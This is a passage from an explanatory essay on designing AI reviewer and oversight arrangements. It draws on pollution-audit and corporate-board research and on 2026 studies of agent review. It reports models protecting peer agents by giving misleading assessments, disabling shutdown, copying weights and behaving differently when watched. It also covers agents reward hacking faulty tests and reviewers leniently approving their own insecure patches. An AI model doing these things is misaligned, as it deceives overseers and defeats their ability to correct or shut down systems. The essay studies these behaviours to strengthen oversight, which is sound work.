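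But Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they cannot separate the effect of random assignment from the rest. They expected the parts to depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants kept choosing their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable despite the checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking readings.

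There is weak evidence about the effects of individual parts of the scheme. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, but all of the scheme's auditors became eligible at once, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected checks. There is no similar evidence for random assignment, the part that matters most for appointment lineage.

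In a parallel experiment, roughly doubling government inspections, from two to four a year per plant, did not by itself significantly reduce pollution, although the regulator cited more plants for violations. Duflo and colleagues reported these preliminary results to their funder in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). They suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from the threat of a penalty.

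Gujarat reformed its pollution audit system in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research centre behind the experiment, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor regulators can choose who audits whom. Plants pay a fixed price for the audit. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work. Random assignment could also suit AI reviewers, as a later section discusses.

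### Token budgets in place of fees

Applying Gujarat's results to AI is an inference, because a newly started model, unlike the private auditors, has no repeat business to protect. Random checks could still help in a different way, because whoever picks the reviewers could use them to identify and drop lenient ones.

The most directly applicable finding from Gujarat is that plants paid too little for audits. Under the old system, they reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors apparently skipped many of the measurements, and even a scrupulous auditor would have lost money doing the full job for 24,000 rupees.

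An AI reviewer's equivalent of a fee is the amount of computing work it is allowed to do, which developers often count in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that Claude Code's "effort" setting controls how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before checking in with the user. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a separate control that gives the model a token allowance for a whole job. The model sees a countdown of its remaining tokens and wraps up as they run low.

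Suppose reading all the code that touches refunds takes 150,000 tokens, and the orchestrator allows the reviewer 40,000. The reviewer can read only about a quarter of the code, but may still give a verdict without mentioning the rest. Someone who sees only the verdict cannot tell that the review was incomplete, so the reviewer should list what it did not read.

A reviewer also depends on the agent it reviews if the two share a budget. Docker's software for running teams of agents lets several agents draw on one spending limit, and the run stops when the money is gone. If a coder and its reviewer share the limit and the coder works first, a wasteful coder can use up the reviewer's money. This does little harm if the organization blocks unreviewed changes, but if it counts a missing review as approval, a faulty change goes through. Giving the reviewer its own allowance, which the orchestrator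 cannot spend or reduce, would prevent this fairly cheaply.

Someone who wants to sway a language model could offer a better job to the person it works for, since offering one to the model makes little sense. Wang tested this in the audit experiment. The client's finance chief objected to the model's estimate and mentioned that the company would soon be recruiting and that the human auditor would have a good chance of being hired. The models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 when the finance chief added a neutral remark of similar length. The models gave way in 52 of the 1,484 trials in which either the finance chief hinted at a job or the auditor's own boss hinted at a promotion, compared with 194 with neutral remarks.

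Most of the studies of human auditors that Wang cites found the opposite, that career and financial incentives draw auditors towards the client's position. However, the hints in this experiment were blatant, and responses to the boss's version varied by model. The three GPT-6 models escalated it in 72% of trials, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

### What the overseer sees

Much of an AI reviewer's context, the text available to it at a given moment, may come from the agents it reviews. For example, the orchestrator's summary of the refund fix might leave out partial refunds.

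A better reviewer may not solve this. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of fact-checking AI-written research, had three agents verify claims separately, then had each one audit the others by choosing between its own answers and theirs. In every pairing, auditing produced more accurate answers than the audited agent had reached alone, but the results were about the same whether the stronger or the weaker agent did the auditing. *DeepFact* concludes that the available evidence, rather than the auditors' skill in judging it, limited the audits.

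Too much information can also weaken a review. Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that Claude performs worse as its context fills up. An orchestrator that passed on every log from a long session could hide the partial-refund fault about as well as one that left out the fault, while appearing more open. Letting the reviewer search the code and logs itself is safer, provided its budget allows it.

### When the reviewed agent can reply

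A reviewed agent may also get to answer the reviewer's objections. Rohit Krishnan's *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Strange Loop Canon, 2026) tested whether such answers could persuade an AI auditor to drop a correct objection. Krishnan built 150 borderline cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and model cards (documents that disclose a model's performance and limits). In each case, the acting agent had some evidence for its decision, but not enough to meet the relevant policy.

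The agent first wrote up its decision, and the auditor gave a private verdict. In most versions the agent then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict. A scorer checked whether the reply contained any new admissible evidence. Krishnan counted it as a failure when the auditor had started out suspicious, received no such evidence and approved anyway, with or without caveats.

In one case, an agent wanted to certify a model that had passed its overall performance threshold but did poorly on support for small businesses. The policy required either disclosure of such a weakness or an approved plan to address it, and the auditor correctly objected that neither was in place. The agent conceded part of the point, but argued that it was reasonable to certify the model with an explicit disclosure and leave the rest to follow-up testing. In cases like this, the objection could end up as a caveat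 in an approval.

Auditors made no false approvals in the 25 cases where the agent could not reply. When the agent could reply, it talked them into a false approval about 12% of the time. Krishnan then instructed the auditors to stay independent and not to accept confidence, urgency or polish in place of evidence, and the rate fell to about 4%. The remaining failures were all in the model-card cases, especially where the auditor had the raw evidence and the agent could see the auditor's full reasoning. Having the raw evidence was not enough to protect the auditor. Seeing the reasoning probably helped the agent target the weakest point of the auditor's objection.

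These are small numbers. If the true failure rate without a reply were also 12%, the chance of seeing no failures in 25 cases would be about 4% (0.88²⁵ ≈ 0.04). That would be fairly good evidence if the 12% were well established, but Krishnan does not give the size of the other groups. If they also had 25 cases each, 12% and 4% would mean three failures and one. Even if replies made no difference, three failures among two groups of 25 would all fall in the same group about 23% of the time.

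Krishnan also worked alone, did not name the models and described the scoring only briefly. The scorer was apparently another model, which had to separate new evidence from good rhetoric, something the auditors sometimes failed to do. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that a model judge could not reliably spot fabricated evidence when simply asked to, and that the researchers needed extra steps to check claims against the evidence. A scorer that mistook rhetoric for evidence would have missed some of the auditors' failures, while an overly strict one would have counted sound arguments as failures.

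Wang's results at first seem to contradict Krishnan's. After the models reached the estimate the documents supported, someone disagreed without giving a reason and asked them to reconsider. The table shows how often the models then moved the estimate in the requested direction. A lower estimate favours the client because it raises reported profit.

| Who objected, and what they wanted | Six GPT-6 and Claude models | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8 27B |
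|---|---|---|---|
| Client's finance chief, lower | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Partner in charge of the audit, lower | 2% | 100% | 90% |
| Client's finance chief, higher | 4% | 92% | 4% |
| Partner in charge of the audit, higher | 25% | 100% | 92% |

Across all nine models, Wang's client obtained a lower estimate in only 2 of 371 trials. But unlike Krishnan's agents, the client disagreed without giving arguments. Wang's models also had documents that settled each item, while Krishnan's auditors had to interpret words such as "material" and "adequately mitigated". Current models plausibly resist pressure without arguments well and are easier to sway with an argument about an unclear standard.

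*Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the effects of bare disagreement and argument, though with small models answering exam questions. Copies of a model answered separately, and one copy could then revise its answer after seeing another's. On medical questions, copies that had started out right kept their answer 80% of the time when they saw only a peer's wrong answer, but 42% of the time when they also saw the peer's full reasoning. Copies that had started out wrong accepted a peer's correct answer 39% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80% of the time when they also saw the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made the models more likely to adopt a peer's answer whether it was right or wrong, without clearly improving their ability to tell good advice from bad.

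Models may change a verdict on a second look even without a reply, so Li and colleagues also asked them to reconsider without showing them one. On the medical questions, the models kept 98% of their right answers. This makes it less likely that Krishnan's auditors changed their verdicts just because they had another turn.

Wang's results for the partner are more worrying for agent organizations. Gemma and Qwen almost never lowered the estimate for the client, but nearly always did so for the partner, who directs the audit. An orchestrator that creates its own reviewer is like the client in having its work judged, and like the partner in giving the reviewer instructions. If the prompt presents the orchestrator as a superior, these models might defer to objections that they would reject from a client. Wang did not test this arrangement, and the six commercial models rarely lowered the estimate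 even for the partner.

### Krishnan's rule for dropping an objection

Krishnan suggests limiting when an auditor may change its mind. If an auditor objects that a required point is unsupported, it should not later approve unless the reviewed agent supplies admissible evidence for that point, or the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why. Krishnan also doubts this rule, because people often change their minds for good reasons without new evidence, as when a better analysis can make the same facts look different.

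In the refund fix, the reviewer objects that nothing shows that partial refunds are calculated correctly, and the orchestrator replies that partial refunds are rare and the team will watch for complaints. That reply gives no evidence that they are calculated correctly, so the rule rightly blocks approval. If the orchestrator instead supplies a passing test for partial refunds, the rule allows approval. The reviewer should then run the test itself, since the orchestrator could have written a bad test or misreported the result.

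Now suppose the orchestrator points out that full and partial refunds use the same calculation, which is in a file the reviewer has already read. This may be a good answer, but it adds no new evidence, and the reviewer has no reason to withdraw the requirement, because partial refunds still have to be correct. If "evidence" means new evidence, the rule blocks a sound correction. To fix this, the rule could also let the reviewer drop an objection after directly checking and citing the specific material, old or new, that meets the requirement. Reinterpretation would then be allowed when it rests on material the reviewer can check.

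Some disputes about judgement would still remain blocked, and Li and colleagues give an idea of how often stricter checking leads a model to reject sound corrections. They compared a general instruction to evaluate messages critically with a stricter procedure, in which the model checked each claim against the problem and then rechecked its own reasoning. With full reasoning on the medical questions, the stricter procedure raised the share of right answers kept from 42% to 67%, but lowered the share of sound corrections accepted from 80% to 57%. Krishnan's experiment could not have detected such a drop, because approval was wrong in every case by design and an auditor that never changed its mind would have scored perfectly.

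Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the reviewer is right. Let *q* be the share of disputes in which its objection is sound, and suppose that dropping a sound objection does *k* times as much harm as keeping a mistaken one. On these figures, the stricter procedure does better when:

25 × *k* × *q* > 23 × (1 − *q*)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the reviewer has to be right in at least 48% of disputes. If a wrong approval is five times as harmful, 16% is enough. These thresholds would differ for other models and tasks, but strictness makes more sense for a payment system than for a draft memo.

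The option to withdraw a requirement is the weaker part of Krishnan's rule. An auditor that an agent has persuaded to withdraw one can probably also write a plausible explanation, as the model-card case suggests. If the requirement comes from company policy, the auditor arguably shouldn't waive it at all. It would be better to leave waivers to the policy's owner, with the reviewer's original objection attached. This would add to the approval load that Romanchuk and Bondar worry about, so it suits organizations where such disputes are fairly rare.

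## Interlocks and agents that review each other

An overseer can depend on an agent it reviews even if that agent had no part in choosing it, briefing it or setting its budget. The agent may also review the overseer's work, or the two may serve together on another body. Such ties are interlocks, which arise when two parties oversee each other or when the same person or agent serves on two bodies.

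Picture three companies joined by the directors they share:

Ash ↔ Maria ↔ Birch ↔ Tomás ↔ Cedar

Maria sits on the boards of Ash and Birch, which gives those companies a direct interlock. Tomás sits on the boards of Birch and Cedar, so those two also have a direct interlock. Ash and Cedar share no director, but they have an indirect interlock because news and favours can travel between them through Birch. If Maria is Ash's chief executive and Birch's chief executive joins Ash's board, Ash and Birch have a reciprocal interlock, and each chief executive helps to oversee the other.

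An appointment lineage can fail to show any of this. Maria would still be judging someone who judges her even if shareholders chose every director without management's help.

### Chief executives on each other's boards

Hallock (1997), in *Reciprocally Interlocking Boards of Directors and Executive Compensation*, collected the names and employers of the directors in 9,804 board seats at America's largest companies in 1992. At about 8% of the companies, the chief executive had a reciprocal interlock with another chief executive, meaning that each sat on the other's board. The share rose to about 20% when Hallock counted ties through any current or retired employee. Randomly reshuffling the directors produced only a fifth as many interlocks, so chance alone does not explain them.

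Hallock had full pay data for 602 companies. Chief executives who sat on each other's boards earned 46% to 52% more than others, depending on how Hallock measured pay. But companies with interlocks tended to be much larger, and large companies pay more. After Hallock controlled for size, industry, and the executive's age and tenure, the gap in salary and bonus shrank to about 7%, which could easily be due to chance.

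Some companies exchange directors because they do business together, as a supplier and its customer might. Hallock found that the companies had a documented business relationship in 36% of the interlocks between chief executives. When Hallock counted those companies as having no interlock, the estimated pay gap rose to as much as 17%. We would expect this increase if the remaining interlocks were more often based on friendship, but the estimate for chief executives themselves was still too imprecise to rule out chance.

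The clearest gap was in extras such as insurance policies and club memberships. Among companies that paid any extras, those with the broader kind of interlock paid their chief executives about 57% more in them, after the same controls. Hallock suggests that extras, being less tangible, are easier for directors to influence than salary. If so, overseers are most likely to do each other favours where few people look.

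*Executive Compensation, Interlocked Compensation Committees, and the 162(M) Cap on Tax Deductibility* reports that salaries fell significantly for executives who gave up an interlock because of a change in US tax law. However, the same change limited how much executive pay companies could deduct from their taxable income, which gave them another reason to cut salaries.

### Ties that the independence test leaves out

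Two people can have obligations to each other without sitting on the same board. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, added social ties to the usual test of independence, which covers only financial and family ties. They found that 87% of boards were independent by the usual test, but only 62% were when social ties also counted. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less and tied pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

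Friendly boards might be more common at badly run companies. Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, addressed this problem by studying directors who died or reached retirement age, since neither event depends much on how the company is doing. Their data covered 2,083 American companies and 20,189 directors from 2000 to 2007. They counted a director as connected to the chief executive if the two had worked at the same outside company, studied at the same school at the same time, or belonged to the same club or charity.

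The sample included 151 departures of connected independent directors and 816 of unconnected ones. From the year before a connected director left to two years after, the company's market value relative to its book value rose by roughly 10%, compared with about 1% when an unconnected director left. The difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Only 17 of the connected departures were deaths, so the result rests mostly on retirements. The improvement was concentrated at companies whose shareholders had few other ways to restrain management.

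Fracassi and Tate also examined takeovers, which a chief executive often proposes and the board must approve. Companies with many directors connected to the chief executive made more bids, and their average bid cost shareholders $473 million, $354 million more than at other companies. American rules introduced after 2002 made boards formally more independent, but Fracassi and Tate found no significant change in the share of directors with ties to the chief executive.

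### What interlocks are good for

Interlocks also spread useful knowledge. If a software project has just failed at Birch, Maria can warn Ash before it signs with the same supplier. Fracassi and Tate cite research suggesting that personal networks improve the decisions of venture capitalists, fund managers and stock analysts by bringing them better information. A chief executive who has worked with someone may also know that they would make a good director, which a stranger could not tell from a CV.

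Most of these benefits do not require a reciprocal tie. Maria can carry the warning from Birch to Ash whether or not Birch's chief executive has any say over her pay. An organization could therefore keep many of its one-way ties for the information they carry and avoid arrangements in which two parties judge each other.

### How agents become interlocked

Suppose the online shop now has separate agents working on refunds, checkout and shipping. They could become interlocked in several ways:

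- **Mutual approval.** The refunds agent approves the checkout agent's changes, and the checkout agent approves the refunds agent's. This is cheap, and both already understand the payment code. It also satisfies a rule that no agent may approve its own work.
- **A reviewer serving many teams.** One reviewer checks all three agents. It can recognise a tax error in checkout because it has just seen the same error in refunds. But if the refunds agent persuades it that rounding errors don't matter, it may stop reporting them in checkout too.
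- **A shared memory.** Each agent has its own reviewer, but the reviewers keep notes in one file. A mistaken note from one reviewer then influences the others.
- **A shared manager.** One agent briefs all the reviewers and can replace them. Three approvals may then reflect a single decision by the manager.

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) describes TRUST, an AI system under development for rating political statements. Three agents on different models rate each statement from a critical, a balanced and a charitable standpoint, and a supervisor agent combines their scores. If the scores differ too much, each agent sees the others' scores and reasoning and rates the statement again. This could correct mistakes, but Li and colleagues found that models shown a peer's reasoning often adopt its answer even when it is wrong, so agreement in the second round is weaker evidence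 than agreement in the first.

The board research may not apply to these arrangements, since a fresh copy of a model has no past favours to repay. Mutual approval is riskier when agents keep memories between jobs, or when a bad review can get an agent replaced.

### A circle of three reviewers

Suppose the shop bans reciprocal review, so the refunds agent (A) reviews the checkout agent (B), B reviews the shipping agent (C), and C reviews A. A check for reciprocal pairs would find nothing wrong, but A can still affect B, which reviews A's own reviewer, C. The same is true of B and C, which can each affect their reviewer's reviewer.

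Leniency could spread around the circle. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each agent normally catches 80% of faults, and that when an agent receives a more lenient review, its own review of the next agent becomes more lenient by half as much.

1. A becomes lenient and catches only 40% of B's faults, a drop of 40 percentage points.
2. B drops by half as much, and catches 60% of C's faults.
3. C drops by half as much again, and catches 70% of A's faults.

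A has weakened C's review of A without ever dealing with C. If A and B had reviewed each other, B would have caught only 60% of A's faults, so adding a third agent reduces the problem but does not remove it. If agents passed on the whole change, C would catch only 40% of A's faults, and the circle would be no better than a pair.

Nobody has measured how much leniency AI reviewers pass on, and copies without memories may pass on none. But a circle can weaken review even without favours. Suppose the shop replaces any agent whose work fails three reviews in a row. A could then remove a strict B by rejecting B's work, and might do so by accident if A had odd standards. The new B might be easier on C, and so on round the circle.

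The shop can break the circle by having someone outside it, rather than B, review C. C would still review A, and A would still review B, but B would review nobody, so no agent could influence its own reviewer through the reviews it gives.

### Models that protect the agents they evaluate

An AI reviewer may go easy on another agent even when it gets nothing in return. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026). They gave eight models jobs such as evaluating another AI agent's work or managing the files that stored that agent's model. Doing the job properly would lead to the other agent being shut down. The instructions told the models about their past dealings with the other agent but never asked them to protect it.

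All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They gave misleading assessments, interfered with the shutdown process, copied the agent's model elsewhere, or followed instructions only when they expected someone to be watching. They did this more often for agents that had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%, but they also did it for agents they recognised as uncooperative.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, a Fortune article, that in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for an agent it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied such an agent's model to another server in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the job openly and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much easier to deal with than a false score, because a person can see it and assign another reviewer.

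These rates are a poor guide to how often a code review would go wrong. They concern shutdown controls and stored models, while a biased code reviewer would more likely overlook a fault or inflate a score. The models also had evidence that another agent's survival was at stake, and a reviewer of the refund fix would have none. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team does not know why the models behave this way. The models may be playing a role, imitating stories in their training data or applying a lesson about avoiding harm too broadly. Google DeepMind had earlier found that models' attempts to save *themselves* in such tests almost vanished when the prompts did not stress the importance of the models' goal. Song says her team's prompts contained no such emphasis. That would rule it out as the cause, but a story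 about a trusted colleague facing shutdown may still prompt a model to act out a rescue.

A later replication with five of the models found the same general pattern, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also included a version with a human employee facing dismissal in place of the AI agent, and the models tested protected the human about as much. Loyalty among AIs is therefore probably not the explanation. The effect of past cooperation matters more for oversight, because a reviewer that works with the same agents for months will build up that kind of history.

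Dietrich proposes hiding the names of the underlying models from TRUST's supervisor, which currently sees which model produced each score. This is easy to do and may help, but Dietrich has not tested it. Potter and colleagues' results suggest that it would be more useful to hide from the reviewer its past dealings with an agent and what will happen to that agent if it fails.

### Cheating that spreads between workers

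Agents can also influence each other through work they all see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. The experiments tested workers, so they show only indirectly how reviewers might behave.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The rules forbade writing code specifically to pass that test, and Vaid counted this as cheating. In team conditions, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The table shows results from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

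| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The last row is the most relevant to oversight. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers who then saw it cheated. One explanation is that the record showed them a method that passed the test when every honest solution failed. Even an entirely independent reviewer can therefore fail to contain a fault if other agents can read what it rejects. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

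Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. About 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating spread somewhat further when an agent's neighbours were seldom connected to each other, as when one reviewer links teams that otherwise have no contact, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

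The same connections also carried warnings. When honest agents in the networks posted that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, but 82% did if it already had. These results parallel the case for interlocks, and they suggest that reviewers should share their warnings before anyone approves the work.

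These results may not generalise far. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on their next problem.

If agents review each other, though, an agent that has learned from its teammates to accept a cheat might approve it in another agent's work. Nobody has tested this directly. The nearest evidence is the earlier finding in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that most verifiers let more cheats through after seeing that the standard evaluator had passed them.

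### When mutual review can guarantee safety

A formal argument also supports having agents check each other. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) consider decisions that several agents make in sequence. They call an agent responsible for a harm if, at some point in the sequence, it could have guaranteed a safe outcome whatever the others did. A process has *k*-oversight if, for every harm that could occur, at least *k* agents are responsible.

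In the main example, six factories take turns dumping one load of waste each into one of three lakes. Each factory can reach two lakes, and a lake's fish die if it receives four loads. One agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. If the first agent puts one load in each lake, no lake can receive more than three, because only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake. The second agent can do the same with its factories, so either agent could prevent the harm alone. The process therefore has two-oversight.

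Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves *k*-oversight, some division among just *k* agents does too. They also give an efficient method for finding such a division or showing that none exists. They remark, without stating it as a theorem, that (*k* + 1)-oversight defends against *k* rogue agents working together. If *k* + 1 agents could each have prevented a harm and at most *k* of them are rogue, at least one honest agent could have prevented it.

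Under this definition, a majority vote does not guarantee even one-oversight. Suppose three reviewers vote in turn on a faulty refund fix. If the majority decides and the first two approve, neither of them could have guaranteed a rejection alone, and the third votes after the outcome is settled, so nobody is responsible. If a single rejection blocks the fix, each reviewer can stop it alone, and the process has three-oversight. However, when everyone has a veto, one mistaken reviewer can block good work.

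The argument allows for collusion among *k* agents but assumes that no others join. Interlocks make this assumption less safe. Suppose each of three reviewers with a veto has a 10% chance of going bad. If they do so independently, all three go bad 0.1% of the time. If instead each remaining reviewer has a 50% chance of joining whenever one or two go bad by themselves, all three go bad about 7.5% of the time. A shared manager undermines the assumption more directly, since an agent that can rewrite all three reviewers' instructions effectively holds all three vetoes.

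The guarantee also depends on an honest agent using its power. Mohsen and Naumov's agents know every earlier decision and which outcomes are harmful. An honest reviewer with a veto may still approve a faulty fix if it reads only the orchestrator's summary.

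## Overseers built from the same model as the agents they review

An overseer with none of the ties described so far can still share the author's blind spots, for example when the online shop's internal audit team reviews the refund fix with its own copy of the model that wrote it. If that model has wrongly learned that tax on a partial refund rounds to the nearest cent, the author will make the error and the reviewer will probably approve it.

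This is a common-cause failure, in which two parties miss the same fault for the same reason, such as a shared component. Shared model ancestry can also weaken a review because a model may prefer output that resembles its own, and may go easy on something it has just done itself. Starting a new conversation reduces that leniency fairly well. Shared blind spots are harder to remove, because models from rival companies have many of the same ones.

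### Leniency towards one's own acts

Coding agents often review their work in the conversation in which they produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested what this does to their judgement, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and four coding and tool-use datasets. They compared three arrangements:

1. In a new conversation, the user shows the model an action and asks for a rating.
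2. The model acts, and in a later turn the user asks it to rate what it did.
3. The model acts and rates the action in a single response.

Khullar and colleagues had models write patches for real software bugs and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers then calculated the chance that a working patch got a higher rating than a faulty one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For patches by GPT-5, the figure was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated them in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 in the same response. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for faulty patches. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, the figure stayed at 0.99.

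In another test, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code, supposedly from its maintainers, that asked for something unsafe. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, so each contained a security weakness. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

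Khullar and colleagues found large shifts in ratings when a model judged its patch within the conversation that had produced it. When they showed models an insecure patch in a new conversation and varied only the stated author, average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, so naming the author did not cause the bias by itself. Giving a model more room to reason brought no consistent improvement. The small effect of the stated author suggests that naming an orchestrator in the prompt may do little to make a reviewer it appointed defer to it. However, an appointer can also give orders, which Khullar and colleagues did not test.

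The bias is easy to miss in testing because developers usually test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote, and the bias is often much weaker there. A reviewer could score 0.99 in testing but 0.89 in use.

The tasks were mostly short, the models' makers have since replaced them, and not every model showed the bias in every setting. The shop can also remedy the bias cheaply by starting a new conversation and pasting in the patch, which costs a little more than a follow-up question because the model has to read the code again. GPT-5's score of 0.99 on its own patches shows that a fresh copy of the author can be a very good reviewer, at least for faults that a project's tests would reveal. The score would be just as high if the tests and the model reflected the same misunderstanding of the tax rules.

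### Preference for familiar output

Even in a new conversation, a model may favour output like its own. Khullar and colleagues cite research that traces this to models giving higher scores to text they would have been likely to write, which includes their own.

The effect extends to other models that make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The models also answered multiple-choice versions, which were used to measure each model's accuracy and how much its mistakes overlapped with the judge's. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, while that model scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions. The same judge marked 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, while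 that model scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

Some of what looks like preference for related models may be shared error. A judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it will accept any mistake it would make itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) isolated this mechanism by using one model's answers as the key for marking others. Although the judges read no prose, they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong. A weak reviewer could therefore reject a stronger model's good work as well as approve a related model's bad work.

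A precise brief may not remove the bias. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on AI in expert services, cites a finding that self-preference persists even when judges follow fully objective criteria. Using a panel of several judges reduced it but did not eliminate it.

### How often two models miss the same fault

Let *p*₁ be the probability that the author misses a fault in its own work, and *p*₂ the probability that the reviewer misses it. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two miss exactly the same faults. Then:

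Pr(both miss) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from failing on the same things. Suppose the author and the reviewer each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same 4% of faults. At *ρ* = 0.5, the extra overlap is 0.5 × 0.16, or 8%, which brings the total to 12%. At *ρ* = 1, the total is 20%, so the reviewer catches none of the faults the author missed.

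A reviewer is only useful for catching faults that the author missed. If both have the same miss rate *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the reviewer misses a share *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*) of those faults. For example, if each catches 80% of all faults and *ρ* = 0.5, the reviewer catches only 40% of the faults the author missed.

Actual models are far from independent. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed slightly more, but more accurate models also agreed more, regardless of who made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer shared 99.9% of their wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A model's vendor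 may therefore be an unreliable indicator of its ancestry.

The problem seems to grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more alike their mistakes were, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

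Newer models fit this pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), AI judges chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.56. Five small models with downloadable weights were right 66% of the time on average, and their errors correlated at 0.20. With these averages in the formula, two of the small judges would both be wrong on about 16% of items, and two of the large ones on about 5%. But when one judge was wrong, the other would also be wrong about 47% of the time among the small judges and 60% among the large ones, so a second large judge would catch a smaller share of the first one's errors.

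Errors in the answer key may explain part of this. If a key is wrong on 3% of items, two perfect judges will appear to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 1. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10% of the labels barely changed the result for small judges, but that finding is less reassuring for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time.

### What a different model adds

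Several recent studies report how much the correlation falls when the second model differs from the first. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online products. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 15 models a mix of standard test questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity.

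| Source | What the table compares | Correlation when alike | Correlation when different |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Two answers from one model; answers from two models | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| *SynthAVE* | Same model family; different families | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen | Same model family; different families | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Same model family; different families | 0.36 | 0.26 |
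| Hossain and colleagues | Large judges from one provider; from different providers | 0.40 | 0.42 |

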